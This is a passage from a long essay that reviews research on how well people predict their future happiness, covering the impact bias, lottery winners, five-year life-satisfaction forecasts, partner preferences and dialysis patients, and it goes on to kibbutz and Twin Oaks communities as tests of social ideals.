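In the first group, the grade made almost no difference to students' happiness in the days after they got it, although they had expected a difference of nearly four points. The extra questions cut the error by about two thirds for students with disappointing grades, who were the great majority. Levine and colleagues also found no significant error among students in the second group who did better than expected. But there were only nine such students, and their forecasts were still more than a point too high, so this is weak evidence that the error had disappeared.

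Asking students whether a grade will affect their overall mood could hint that it may not. But in a fourth experiment, 98 percent of the students who saw the extra questions said they had taken the grade into account. These students were also more likely to have understood the general question as intended, which explained part of the improvement.

Levine and colleagues then pooled 84 studies with 9,870 participants. When researchers asked about feelings in general after a delay, people had overestimated their feelings by 0.80 standard deviations on average. When they asked about feelings towards the event straight after it, the average error was close to zero. When they asked about the event after a delay, the average error was 0.37, which was not significantly different from zero.

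That last figure's failure to reach significance is little evidence that people are accurate, because only seven entries in the table of studies fall into this category and their results vary widely. Five show overestimates of between 0.58 and 0.80, and the other two show underestimates. The table also lists Gilbert's break-up study at −0.10, which would mean no overestimate, although the original paper reported a large one. A single questionable entry among 156 effect sizes cannot change the averages much.

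Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert's 2013 reply, *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well*, criticized the experiments and the way studies were selected and coded for the meta-analysis. It maintained that people overestimate both the intensity and the duration of their feelings. An older argument, which Levine and colleagues themselves discuss, could also support this position. If people hear "in general" and think only of the election, that may itself be focalism, since someone who understood that the question was about her whole life and answered it that way would not make the error.

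Levine and colleagues replied the same year with *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*. They argued that the size of the bias depends on whether researchers ask about feelings towards the event or feelings in general.

Both camps accept that people overestimate how much a single event will change their general mood. They disagree about how much of this error comes from poor self-knowledge and how much from a badly worded question. If the wording is to blame, people's stated visions may be accurate but still easy to misread. When the bookkeeper says "I'd be so happy", she may well mean that she would be happy whenever she thought about her freedom, and she may be right. But a policymaker who reads this as a forecast of her average day will overestimate how happy she will be.

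The same distinction applies to the bookkeeper. Her later endorsement is a judgment about having stopped work, while her experienced well-being also reflects everything else in her day. Going by the election results, her vision should be a better guide to her endorsement than to her moods.

Christophe and Hansenne followed the advice to ask about the event itself. They had 295 people at a Belgian university hospital each pick an event from their own lives that was four weeks away and almost certain to happen, such as signing for a new home, having dinner at a mother-in-law's house or telling relatives about a bad diagnosis. People forecast how they would feel on a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 10 (extremely good), and the researchers phoned them within eight hours of the event to ask how they felt. The average forecast was 6.99, and the average report was 7.49.

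Events turned out half a point better than people had expected. The difference was larger for unpleasant events, matching the familiar finding that bad things are less bad than people fear. People also enjoyed pleasant events slightly more than they had predicted, which goes against the impact bias.

How well people predict their feelings may also depend on which emotion researchers ask about. Aitken and colleagues (2021) found that people about to run a race overestimated how nervous and frustrated they would feel but underestimated their confidence and pride. Recent studies of single emotions have mostly looked at agitated ones, such as excitement, anger and fear. There is very little research on contentment, which would be more relevant here because the life the bookkeeper describes sounds more contented than exciting.

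### How much a forecast tells you

In a 2012 meta-analysis, Michael Mathieu and Samuel Gosling used both measures and found that absolute accuracy was poor and relative accuracy was better. Across 16 studies, the average correlation between forecast and reported feeling was 0.28. Levine and colleagues note that this is close to the 0.30 in their own election study when they asked about feelings in general.

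A correlation of 0.28 is well above zero but quite modest. Its square is 0.08, so differences in people's forecasts account for about 8 percent of the variation in how they later feel. If forecasts and later feelings follow the usual bell-shaped distributions, the person with the higher forecast should turn out happier in about 59 of 100 randomly chosen pairs. That may be accurate enough for Gosling's clinic, but it is rather weak grounds for telling someone to give up her job.

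The correlation also depends on who is in the sample. When Levine and colleagues asked specifically about Obama's victory, it rose to 0.89, but much of that must come from having both camps in one sample. Anyone who knew which candidate a student supported could have guessed fairly well how happy the student would be about the result. In the exam study, students' average feelings about the grade in each group were close to the forecasts, yet the correlation across individuals was only 0.31. Levine and colleagues point out that "lower than expected" covered everything from a slight disappointment to a failed exam. The result is still a useful warning for anyone who averages thousands of visions, because the average forecast can be right while most of the individual forecasts are wrong.

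Very few of these studies test whether people can rank their own options, since each person would have to live through more than one.

### When the event does have lasting effects

Some events can affect people for months, even though the impact bias may suggest that nothing affects them for long. Stavrova et al. (2026), in *Trajectories of Psychological Outcomes During the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, tracked how voters changed around the election. They note that earlier research on well-being after electoral wins and losses had produced mixed findings. According to the University of Mannheim's *Changes in Psychological Well-Being and Personality due to Elections*, Republican supporters reported more well-being, optimism, sense of control over their lives and trust in institutions, and less cynicism. Supporters of the losing side changed in the opposite direction, and their changes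 were still measurable up to four months later.

An election result is unusual because, unlike a football result, it keeps having consequences. Four months after the vote, the new president had been in office for several weeks, and people who disliked him had new reasons every day to think about the result. The bookkeeper's decision to stop working probably falls somewhere in between, because her relief may wear off but she will still have nowhere to go each Monday.

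*Psychological Forecasting in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2026) assessed how accurately people predicted their emotional reactions to the election and changes in their enduring psychological traits. Research in this field has rarely examined predictions about traits, though people often make them implicitly when they describe an ideal future. The bookkeeper, for example, assumes that after five years at home she will be as sociable and self-assured as she is now.

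### Getting better forecasts

Experience of an event does not seem to help people predict their feelings about it as much as one would expect. Christophe and Hansenne asked people how often they had been through their chosen event, and those with more experience were no more accurate. Neither were people with higher scores for emotional intelligence, although some earlier studies had found them to be more accurate.

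Memory may partly explain why people mispredict their feelings. Morewedge, Gilbert and Wilson (2005) asked train passengers to recall a time they had missed a train. They recalled occasions about as bad as those other passengers named when asked for their worst, and then based their forecasts on these untypical memories. When the bookkeeper imagines having her days free, she is likely to think of one glorious week in June. An interviewer could ask her to recall several free weeks, including a wet one in February.

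A survey about ideal futures could easily include the exercises that improved forecasts in the experiments. Before people say how happy they would be, they could write out an ordinary day in that future hour by hour, as the football fans did. They could also answer separate questions about how they would feel about having that life and how they would feel in general while living it. In the exam study, the correlation between forecast and reported mood was 0.48 with the extra questions and 0.23 without them, though a difference of that size between two groups of about ninety people could just about be due to chance.

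In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice*, Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009) tested whether people could predict their feelings from someone else's experience instead of imagining the event. Women forecast how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a particular man. Some saw his photograph and a profile he had written. Others saw only a rating from a woman they didn't know who had just been on a date with him. The women who saw only the rating made errors about half as large. Most of the women nevertheless thought the photograph and profile would be the better guide.

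The method works as long as people react fairly similarly to the same thing. Suppose women who have stopped working rate an ordinary day at 6.5 on average, and nearly all their ratings are within a point of that. A bookkeeper who expects to rate her days at 9 if she stops working would make a better prediction by choosing 6.5, even if she knows nothing else about these women. But if half of them rate their days at 9 and the other half at 4, then 6.5 is wrong for everyone, and she has to find out which half she resembles.

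What she asks them also matters. If she asks whether they are glad they stopped, they will tell her how they feel when they think about having stopped. Their answers may also reflect loyalty to a decision they can't undo, a worry Harman considered about parents. She would learn more about their days by asking what they did yesterday and how it felt.

### From an exam to a way of life

Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, observe that earlier research has mostly examined specific, often rare events, such as election results, and has paid less attention to everyday feelings. Most of these events are still of a familiar kind. The students in Levine's experiments, for example, had taken exams before and knew what a bad grade was like. Researchers also usually collected people's reports within days or months. The tenure study covered a longer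 period, but the people who reported their feelings were not the ones who had predicted them.

People may predict their feelings about a way of life better or worse than their feelings about an event. A way of life contains many more things to overlook. If students focus on a dormitory's architecture and overlook the friends they will share it with, they will probably overlook much more when they picture a world without paid work. They also have no memories of such a world to draw on.

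On the other hand, a student soon stops thinking about a grade, while a person who stops working spends most of her waking hours differently. This could change how she feels even when she isn't thinking about having stopped, because she spends the morning in a garden instead of at a desk. People in the football and exam studies overestimated their reactions largely because the event took up so little of their time, so one can't assume that people overestimate the effect of stopping work by as much. The bookkeeper might even underestimate the change if she thinks mainly about the cello and forgets how much of her present bad temper comes from the commute.

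## People who got the life they wanted

The best way to find out whether the bookkeeper would value a life without paid work would be to follow women like her for years after they stopped. Nobody has done quite that, but researchers have studied people who already have something that others include in their visions of an ideal life, such as a fortune or a spouse. They compared these people with people who lack it, or with their own earlier expectations.

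The main reason to expect disappointment is hedonic adaptation, in which an event affects a person's feelings less as they get used to it. Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell argued in 1971 that people adapt to almost any new situation and drift back to their earlier level of happiness. Charles Carver and Michael Scheier later proposed that emotions depend on how fast important circumstances are changing, rather than on how good they are. If so, the bookkeeper would be delighted in her first free months but feel ordinary a year later, even though her days were just as free. If this happened with everything people want, which ideal they reached would make little difference to their long-run mood.

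### Money

Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman tested the theory in *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978). They compared 22 major winners of the Illinois State Lottery with a comparison group of 22 people from the same areas who had not won, and with 29 people paralyzed in accidents. They expected ordinary pleasures to seem flat next to the thrill of winning, and the new pleasures that money buys to wear off. On a scale from 0 to 5, winners rated their present happiness at 4.0 and the comparison group rated theirs at 3.8, a difference that could easily be chance. Winners took less pleasure than the comparison group in everyday things such as eating breakfast or hearing a joke.

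In the 1978 study of lottery winners and accident victims, the accident victims rated their happiness at about 3.0, well below the comparison group, and there were too few winners to show whether winning had an effect. Yet people often retell the study as proof that neither a fortune nor paralysis makes any lasting difference. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) converted the 1978 result for winners into an effect per $100,000 and got a gain of 0.014 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.025. If every dollar has the same effect, the 1978 data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.4 standard deviations to a gain of about 0.7 for the average prize, which was about $1.2 million in roughly today's dollars.

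Their own study is much larger. In 2016 Sweden's statistics office sent questionnaires to lottery players 5 to 22 years after their draws, and 3,362 people, or 69 percent, responded. Together they had won about $277 million.

How the researchers chose whom to compare matters more than the size of the sample. Brickman and his colleagues found their comparison group through the phone book, and people who buy lottery tickets may differ from people who don't. Lindqvist and colleagues compared players who had the same chance of winning, so only luck decided who got more. In one lottery, they matched each big winner with four people of the same sex and birth year who held the same number of tickets that month and won no large prize. In another, scratch-card winners go on television, where a draw determines the size of their prize, so the researchers could compare people who had drawn different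 amounts from the same set of prizes.

The researchers did not mention lotteries in the letter that came with the questionnaire, so it gave nobody a reason to answer as a winner. They also published their analysis plan before seeing any answers, so they could not pick the most striking result afterwards.

| Outcome | Effect of $100,000 (standard deviations) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with finances | 0.067 | 0.012 |
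| Life satisfaction | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Happiness | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Mental health | 0.013 | 0.016 |

The gains in both kinds of satisfaction are more than about twice their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The gains in happiness and mental health could be zero. The gain in life satisfaction is small, about 0.07 points per $100,000 on a scale from 0 to 10. If the effect grows in proportion to the prize, a $500,000 prize would raise life satisfaction by about 0.35 points.

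The gain in life satisfaction showed no sign of fading, however. It was 0.058 standard deviations per $100,000 among people who had won at least 11 years earlier, so they had not fully adapted to the money. Nobody answered the survey within five years of the draw, so it could have missed a short-lived burst of delight. Lindqvist and colleagues add that the year in which people won was not random, so earlier and later winners may differ in other ways.

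Economists working between 1978 and 2020 had reported much larger gains in mental health, using samples with mostly small prizes. Lindqvist and colleagues calculate that one such study, published by Lindahl in 2005, had a 6.5 percent chance of detecting an effect of plausible size. If a study that weak produces a significant result, it will overstate the effect almost sevenfold on average and get the direction wrong about one time in six. A reader who knew only the older literature could have concluded either that money has no effect or that it has a very large one.

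For the bookkeeper, the Swedish results are better evidence about "a secure income" than about stopping work. Earlier research on the same lotteries found that winners spent their money slowly and cut their working hours only modestly. Most of the rise in life satisfaction also seems to come through money, because adjusting for people's satisfaction with their finances shrinks the rise by 73 percent. Winners may also have been happier with their spare time, but the evidence was too weak to rule out chance.

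The researchers also did not know what the players had expected before the draw. If someone dreamed of a prize for twenty years and it raised her life satisfaction by a third of a point, whether her dream was accurate depends on how large a gain she had expected.

### Looking five years ahead

From 1991 to 2004, interviewers for the German Socio-Economic Panel, which surveys the same households every year, asked people how satisfied they were with their lives, all things considered, from 0 to 10, and then "how do you think you will feel in five years?" Schwandt (2015), in *Unmet Aspirations as an Explanation for the Age U-shape in Wellbeing*, matched 132,609 of these forecasts, made by 23,161 people, with the same people's ratings five years later.

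People in their twenties overestimated their later satisfaction by about 0.7 points, or roughly 10 percent. The error shrank steadily after thirty and vanished at around 55. Older people underestimated their later satisfaction, by about 0.3 points at age 68. Average satisfaction in the survey fell from the early twenties to the mid-fifties and then rose until the late sixties, and people anticipated neither the fall nor the recovery. The pattern was much the same for men and women and in East and West Germany. It also appeared within the same individuals as they grew older, so it is not just a difference between generations.

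At fifty, the bookkeeper is close to the age at which forecasts are right on average. That is little reassurance about her own forecast, because large errors in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, Schwandt found that more educated people had larger average errors, with forecasts that were too high when they were young and too low when they were old. But less educated people made larger errors when the direction was ignored.

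The survey also doesn't show why a forecast failed. Suppose a man of 23 expects his life satisfaction to be 8 in five years, but at 28 it is 7. He may not have got the job he wanted, or he may have got it and found it dull. His vision of a good life would be mistaken only in the second case. Schwandt acknowledges that his data can't distinguish between the two.

He has an idea about what the disappointment does, though. In his model, a person's satisfaction is the value of her circumstances minus regret about all the times life fell short of what she expected:

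satisfaction = value of circumstances − r × (sum of past and present disappointments),

where r is the strength of regret. Suppose the bookkeeper's free life is worth 7 and r is 0.2. If she had expected to be at 7, she is at 7. If she had expected to be at 8, regret pulls her down, and being lower makes the disappointment larger, which pulls her down a little more. She settles at 6.75, because her shortfall is then 1.25 and a fifth of that is 0.25. She has exactly the same garden and cello in both cases.

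In such a model, people who imagine a life in glowing terms are slightly less satisfied when they get it. Schwandt finds that the model closely reproduces the German curves if optimism declines with age and regret peaks at around fifty. He derived both age patterns from the curves he was trying to explain, however, so the close fit is limited support for the model. The idea is still plausible, and if it is right, interviewers who encourage people to dream do them a little harm.

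### After a wedding or a funeral

Odermatt and Stutzer (2017), in *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, used the same survey to study particular events. They took each person's forecast from the first interview after a marriage, separation, divorce, death of a spouse, job loss or disability, and compared it with the person's life satisfaction five years later. Because some people are always gloomy, they measured both against the same person's life satisfaction several years before the event. They also adjusted for age, which strongly affects the forecasts.

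Their results for the unwelcome events, in points on the scale from 0 to 10, were as follows.

| Event | Expected effect after five years | Actual effect after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Death of spouse | −0.62 | +0.02 |
| Unemployment | −0.38 | −0.16 |
| Unemployment because a plant closed | −0.63 | −0.14 |
| Disability | −0.49 | −0.29 |

People were too pessimistic in every row, although the error for disability is only borderline statistically significant. The table includes plant closures because people who lose their jobs may differ from those who keep them, perhaps by being more pessimistic to begin with. A plant closure puts all the workers out of a job regardless of temperament, and the error in that row was no smaller.

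Widows and widowers expected to recover, but only halfway. In the first interview they were 1.24 points below their earlier level and expected to be 0.62 below it in five years, but by then they were back to it. In the projection bias formula, α was about one half. Part of the error could be a failure to foresee a new partner, but people who were still widowed five years later had made similar errors. They seem to have underestimated how far they would adapt to the loss itself.

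Newly married people got something most of them presumably wanted, but they overestimated how satisfied they would be in five years. Odermatt and Stutzer found no reliable error in either direction among people who had separated or divorced.

These forecasts avoid the wording problem that Levine and colleagues raised, because the German interviewers asked only about life as a whole, both times. A recent widow will be thinking of her husband anyway, but the questionnaire didn't prompt her to. She had also lived in her new situation for some weeks or months when she made her forecast, so she had an easier task than someone describing an ideal future from a distance.

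People answered the question about the future immediately after the one about the present, and may have given a similar number without much thought. That would make sad people look too pessimistic and happy people too optimistic, which is the pattern in the data. People might also use the scale differently after a tragedy, so that a widow's 7 means something different from a 7 she gave while her spouse was alive.

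How quickly people adapt probably depends on what they get. *Happiness research* (2019), the University of Basel's announcement of the study, explains that people adapt easily to material goods but less easily to social circumstances, so they are most likely to choose badly when they trade one for the other. A typical case would be a man who accepts a longer commute for a bigger house, then gets used to the house but still misses the friends he now sees less often.

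Replication Index (2026), a website that reviews psychology research, similarly argues that adaptation theory fails to explain couples who live happily together for fifty years. A defender of the theory could reply that such couples may have had cheerful temperaments to start with. Even so, a theory that the effects of every change wear off is also hard to reconcile with the Swedish winners.

### Reaching one's aims

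Perhaps what people aim at matters more than whether they succeed. In *The path taken*, Niemiec, Ryan and Deci (2008) surveyed recent university graduates about their aspirations over a year to test self-determination theory. The theory holds that people need autonomy, competence and close ties to others to thrive. Intrinsic aspirations, such as personal growth and close relationships, are supposed to satisfy these needs directly. Extrinsic ones, such as wealth and fame, depend on rewards or other people's admiration.

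Graduates who placed more importance on either kind of aspiration, intrinsic or extrinsic, tended to attain more of it. Those who attained more of their intrinsic aspirations also had better psychological health, apparently because the three needs were better satisfied. Those who attained more of their extrinsic aspirations showed no improvement in psychological health and had more signs of ill-being. Niemiec and colleagues conclude that reaching a goal is not always good for people.

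If this is right, people can get exactly what they asked for and be worse off. But the evidence is thin for such a broad conclusion. The sample was 147 graduates, according to Baer (2014), all of them young adults at the start of their careers. Few people get rich or famous within a couple of years of leaving university, so "attaining wealth" probably meant a good first salary. Such salaries often come with long hours in an unfamiliar city, which could explain the ill-being even if the money did no harm. The graduates also rated their own progress, and someone in a good mood may feel that she has grown as a person and that her friendships are deep.

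The measures also overlap, since a woman who says she has achieved close relationships has nearly said that her need for close ties is satisfied. People with friends generally feel better, so some link between intrinsic aims and health would appear regardless of the theory. The Swedish lottery study is a better test of money's effects because winners were chosen at random, and it found effects on happiness and mental health that were close to zero but not negative. The two studies don't quite conflict, because lottery winners don't have to spend years pursuing money.

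### The partner they described

Many people's ideal lives include a partner, and they can usually say what sort. In *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*, Paul Eastwick and colleagues (2025) asked 10,358 people in 43 countries how much they wanted each of 35 traits in a partner. Participants also rated their actual partner or, if single, someone they might want as a partner on the same traits, and said how positively they felt about that person.

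It is hard to tell whether people's ideals are any guide from how happy they are when they get what they wanted. Suppose the bookkeeper wants a kind man, marries one and is delighted with him. Nearly everyone wants a kind partner, so a woman who had never thought about her ideals would probably have been delighted with him too. To see whether the bookkeeper's own ideal matters, we need a trait she wants more than other people do. If she cares unusually strongly about music, we can ask whether a musical husband pleases her more than he would please a woman who cares little about it.

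The researchers therefore looked at whether a person wanted each trait more or less than average, and whether their partner had it more or less than the average partner. They then checked how well these two patterns matched across all 35 traits. People whose partners matched their preferences one standard deviation better liked their partners about 0.19 standard deviations more.

Some of that still came from traits everyone likes. When the researchers also accounted for how well the partner matched the average person's ideal, the effect of matching someone's individual ideal fell to 0.11. For single traits, it averaged only 0.04. A person who says she particularly wants a funny partner is hardly more pleased by one than anyone else is.

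Eastwick and colleagues found similar effects among the participants who had reported their ideals before their relationship began. This suggests that the effects don't just reflect people revising their ideals to resemble their partners.

So people do know something about what they in particular would like in a partner, but not much. Their stated ideals can still be useful, because the part they share with other people can be a good guide even when the personal part is weak.

 

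A government that wanted to help people find good company would benefit from knowing that everyone values kindness. A matchmaker who followed each client's list of special requirements would do only slightly better than one who ignored the lists and introduced everyone to kind people.

### Whose valuation counts?

Some of the best evidence on how people misjudge unfamiliar lives comes from studying lives nobody would choose. Hemodialysis patients have failing kidneys and spend hours at a time attached to a machine that cleans their blood, usually three times a week. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues gave handheld computers to 49 patients and 49 healthy people of similar age and background. For a week, the devices prompted them at unpredictable moments to record their mood.

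The researchers found no evidence that the dialysis patients' moods were worse than those of the healthy group. Healthy people who imagined being on dialysis predicted much worse moods than the patients reported. People recorded their feelings during the week, so the patients could not have been remembering a bad week as better than it was. With 49 people in each group, the study could have missed a small difference, but it is unlikely to have missed one as large as the healthy people predicted.

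Patients' moods alone don't show that dialysis does them no harm. A patient can be cheerful most of the day and still badly want to be off the machine because she can't travel or keep her old job.

A colostomy is an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. Some patients have one for life, and others can later have it reversed. To measure how people value life with a colostomy, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering Colostomies?*, asked them to imagine ten more years with one and to say how much of that time they would give up to live the rest without it.

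Current patients would give up about 19 months on average, and former patients about 43. On a scale where full health is 1, current patients valued life with a colostomy at roughly 0.84 and former patients at roughly 0.64. Members of the public, most of whom had never had a colostomy, gave answers close to the former patients'.

The public and the patients might disagree because most of the public are guessing what the patients' lives are like. It is harder to explain why former patients agree with the public, since they have experienced both lives and most of the public have experienced only one.

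Former patients may have forgotten how well they coped, or they may remember the illness and surgery around the colostomy better than the ordinary weeks in between. Now that they are well, they may also have gone back to judging life with a colostomy as healthy people do. If any of these explanations is right, current patients are the more reliable judges. But current patients have a reason to accept a condition they can't change, and they may have stopped thinking about what they are missing, as in the adaptive preferences Elster described. In that case, former patients would be more reliable because they no longer have that reason.

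No measurement can settle this, because the two groups may differ in what they care about as well as what they know. Which group to consult depends partly on the decision. A surgeon who wants to tell a frightened patient how she will feel in two years should ask people who have a colostomy now. A health service deciding how much to spend on reversing colostomies has a harder problem. If it listens to current patients, reversal looks less valuable because they have coped so well.

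The same disagreement could arise over an ideal. Suppose women who have stopped working rate that life at 8, women who stopped and then went back rate it at 5, and women who have never stopped expect it to be a 9. The bookkeeper is in the last group, and she can fairly safely discount its 9. Choosing between the 8 and the 5 is much harder, and it would help her to know why some women went back.

### Who is left to ask

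It would also help her to know how many women went back to work. Suppose 100 women stop working. Sixty rate life without paid work at 8 and carry on, while forty rate it at 4 and return to work within two years. An investigator who interviews the women still not working after five years will report an average of 8, though the average for all 100 was 6.4.

Selection can also happen before anyone gets what they want. People who reach an ideal may have been healthier, richer or more determined than those who did not, and they might have been satisfied anyway. Lottery studies avoid this problem because winners are chosen at random. Researchers can't randomly assign happy marriages or musical talent, so they compare people with their own earlier selves, as Odermatt and Stutzer did. That removes lasting differences in temperament but not changes that happen at the same time as the event. If a woman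 marries in the year she recovers from an illness, the satisfaction she gains from recovering will look like an effect of the marriage.

Asking people afterwards what they once wanted can introduce another selection bias, because they may misremember. Someone who once wanted to be a concert cellist and became a contented bookkeeper may tell an interviewer at sixty that she always wanted a quiet life. Unless someone recorded her ideal at twenty, she will count as someone who got what she wanted. Of the studies above, only the German panel, the graduate survey and part of Eastwick's sample recorded, before the outcome, what people hoped for or expected.

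Like the bookkeeper's free time, a lottery prize may please its winner partly because her neighbors don't have one. If everyone in Sweden won $500,000, prices would rise and the money would make nobody richer than their neighbors. The lottery results are therefore weak evidence about a future in which machines make everybody wealthy, although they give some reason to doubt that wealth alone would transform people's moods.

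East Germany is the closest case in this literature to a whole population getting a new society. Between the fall of the Berlin Wall and German reunification in 1990, interviewers asked East Germans how satisfied they expected to be in five years. According to Odermatt and Stutzer's summary, a 2009 study by Paul Frijters and colleagues found that the forecasts were clearly too optimistic at first and that the errors shrank substantially within about five years. Schwandt does not count this as a bias, because people had good reason to be hopeful. Chancellor Helmut Kohl had promised them "blooming landscapes", but many lost their jobs.

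East Germans may thus have been right that they would enjoy prosperity and wrong only about how soon it would come. Unlike people who imagine a world without work, they could look at West Germany, where millions already lived under the system they were about to join. This doesn't seem to have made them more realistic. Those who lived near the border were more over-optimistic than the rest, as were those who moved west.

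## Communities founded on a vision of the good society

An intentional community is a group of people who agree on how a society should work and go to live that way together, rather than joining an existing system as East Germans did. These communities are the nearest thing to a test of a stated social ideal, because the founders write the ideal down in advance and members then live under it, sometimes for decades, while remaining free to change the rules or leave. Two well-documented cases are the Israeli kibbutz and Twin Oaks, a commune in Virginia.

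### What the kibbutz founders wanted

Young Jewish immigrants, mostly from Eastern Europe, set up the first kibbutz, Degania, near the Sea of Galilee in 1910. *Lessons from the Kibbutz on the Equality-Incentives Trade-Off* (Abramitzky, 2011) describes their hope of creating a "new human being" who would care more about the group than about himself. Members owned no private property, ate in a communal dining hall and got an equal share of the income whatever work they did. By 1995 there were 268 kibbutzim with about 120,000 members.

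Children lived in separate houses with others their own age. They spent the late afternoon and evening with their parents, who then took them back and put them to bed. *"Children of the Dream" Revisited* (Aviezer, Van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1994) attributes this arrangement partly to the founders' wish to end the father's absolute authority and the mother's economic dependence on him. The founders also wanted women to work alongside men, men to help care for children, and children to grow up used to sharing.

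Communal sleeping was partly an ideal and partly a way to keep children safe in a poor and dangerous place. In the early settlements the children's house was the only brick building, and the adults slept in tents.

### Bringing the children home

Some members had doubts about communal sleeping as early as the 1950s. Pressure to end it grew in the 1960s and 1970s, and by the early 1990s only 3 of about 260 kibbutzim still practiced it.

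This looks like a real change of mind. Growing prosperity made it possible to build larger family homes, but many kibbutzim kept adding bedrooms in the 1980s, when they were in serious financial trouble and had to borrow heavily to do it. Most parents were satisfied with the change afterwards, including many who had opposed it.

Women led the campaign against communal sleeping. Communal child care had not freed them as the founders intended. Men never took jobs in the children's houses, so women still did that work, and many found their other job options frustrating. Aviezer and colleagues report that many of them invested in motherhood instead. The mothers were therefore judging communal sleeping in a community that had kept only part of its promise to them. A woman who had become an engineer, and whose husband worked in the children's house, might have felt differently about where her son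 slept.

Still, independent evidence suggests that the nights were a problem. Two watchwomen looked after every child under twelve, listening through intercoms and making rounds. The pair changed each week, so the woman who came to a crying baby was often someone the baby barely knew. Sagi, van IJzendoorn and colleagues, in *Sleeping Out of Home in a Kibbutz Communal Arrangement*, compared 23 infants who slept communally with 25 from kibbutzim where infants slept at home. They briefly separated each infant from the mother in an unfamiliar room and watched how the infant behaved when she returned. They classed 48 percent of the communal sleepers as securely attached to their mothers, compared with 80 percent of the home sleepers.

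The two groups were similar in temperament, daytime care and how their mothers played with them. But families were not randomly assigned to kibbutzim, and the kibbutzim that kept communal sleeping tended to be more traditional in other ways. The children generally grew up to be well-functioning adults, although some studies found that they formed less intimate friendships.

Aviezer and colleagues conclude that collective education on the kibbutz failed in its ambition to produce a new type of human being. They also credit it with providing high-quality daytime care for every child. Kibbutz parents kept the daytime care but rejected communal sleeping at night.

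In a later article, *Balancing the family and the collective in raising children*, Aviezer, Sagi and Van IJzendoorn call communal sleeping "predestined to end". That is easier to say in hindsight. The practice lasted more than half a century, and it might have lasted longer if there had been no money for extra bedrooms.

### The end of equal pay

The cost of those bedrooms helped to weaken another part of the ideal, the equal sharing of income. Kibbutzim had borrowed heavily to build them and to improve their dining halls and swimming pools, at a time when inflation made loans easy to repay. In 1985 the Israeli government acted to stop the inflation. Interest rates rose sharply, lenders linked loans to the cost of living, and many kibbutzim could not repay their debts. All kibbutzim had shared income equally until then, but most stopped over the following years.

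Braude (2019), in *Review of "The Mystery of the Kibbutz"*, notes that many economists may think this decline was inevitable, because equal sharing gives members little reason to work hard and the most productive members a reason to leave. The worry about effort seems overstated, since kibbutz members worked longer hours on average than other Jewish Israelis in every Israeli census from 1961 to 1995. Abramitzky (2018), in *The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, tries to explain how kibbutzim did so well for so long despite these incentives.

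The second worry was more serious. Abramitzky (2007), in *The Limits of Equality*, a draft of an article published the following year, treats equal pay as a kind of insurance. People join before they know how much they will be able to earn. Suppose half of them turn out to be able to earn 10 in the city and half only 4, so the average is 7. The kibbutz also owns property worth K per member, and anyone who leaves loses their share of it. With equal pay, everyone gets 7 + K. The high earners stay only if that is at least 10, so K must be at least 3. More generally, equal pay can hold everyone only if

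K ≥ ½(high earnings − low earnings).

If a debt crisis cuts K from 3 to 1, equal pay would give everyone 8, and the high earners would leave to earn 10 elsewhere. To keep them, the kibbutz would have to pay them 10, which would leave 6 for the low earners, so equal pay would end even though no one had changed their mind about equality.

Abramitzky used the crisis to test this, because how badly it hit a kibbutz depended largely on luck and on when its loans fell due. New regulations also stopped kibbutzim from covering one another's debts. Among 184 kibbutzim, an average one had about a 14 percent chance of keeping full equality, compared with about 26 percent for one that was a standard deviation wealthier. Belonging to the more socialist of the two main movements also raised the chance, from about 14 to 23 percent.

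Abramitzky concludes that wealth mattered more than ideology. Wealth alone accounted for 14 percent of the variation in equality between kibbutzim, and ideology alone for 6 percent. However, he had to measure ideology by which movement a kibbutz belonged to and how its members voted, which are weak measures of how strongly they believed in equal pay. A better measure might have narrowed the gap. Wealth and ideology together accounted for only 17 percent, so most of the variation had other causes.

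Most kibbutzim moved to what they call a "safety net", in which members keep part of what they earn and share the rest so that nobody falls too low. The ideal of mutual support seems to have lasted. In a survey of over a thousand members in the late 1960s, economic security ranked second among the aims of kibbutz life, after establishing a just society. In surveys over the two decades before Abramitzky's draft, the vast majority still thought that members' guarantee to support one another was crucial to the kibbutz's future.

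### Founders, children and leavers

A kibbutz could also drop an ideal because the people who held it died and their children never shared it. Later generations were born into the life instead of choosing it as the founders had, and researchers have found each generation less committed to the ideology than the one before. But this does not seem to be the main reason equal pay ended, because Abramitzky found that kibbutzim with older members were less likely to keep it. He suggests that older people, who could not easily start again elsewhere, depended on the earnings of the young and had the most to lose if the young left. Older members might therefore have voted for unequal pay while still believing in equality.

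People born on a kibbutz are important witnesses because they never agreed to the experiment. Burla's *From Kibbutz to Perth* profiles Nachshon Goltz, who calls his upbringing on Kibbutz Ruhama a "cruel psychological experiment" and whose allegations contributed to a class action against the Israeli state. One man's account can't show how most children felt, and others remember their childhoods fondly. But even if his parents' generation was happy with the arrangement, that did not amount to consent on his behalf.

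Abramitzky followed a sample of kibbutz members between the 1983 and 1995 censuses, when all kibbutzim still shared income equally, and found that over 20 percent had left by the end. People with at least a high school education were about 10 percentage points more likely to leave than those without, and people in highly skilled jobs were about 8 points more likely to leave. These decisions test whether members still chose kibbutz life after living it, but they are hard to interpret. An engineer who left may have loved the kibbutz but wanted a higher salary more, and a cook who disliked it may have stayed because everything she had worked for belonged to the kibbutz and she had no savings.

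### Twin Oaks

In 1967 eight people started Twin Oaks on a farm in Virginia. They took their plan from *Walden Two*, the Skinner novel in which Karnofsky saw fake smiles. Kathleen Kinkade, one of the eight, described the early years in *A Walden Two Experiment* (1973) and looked back in *Is It Utopia Yet?* (1994). Hilke Kuhlmann compared Twin Oaks with other communities inspired by the novel in *Living Walden Two* (2005). Readers can use these books to compare the novel with what the members did.

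| In the novel | At Twin Oaks |
|---|---|
| Common property and an equal standard of living | Kept |
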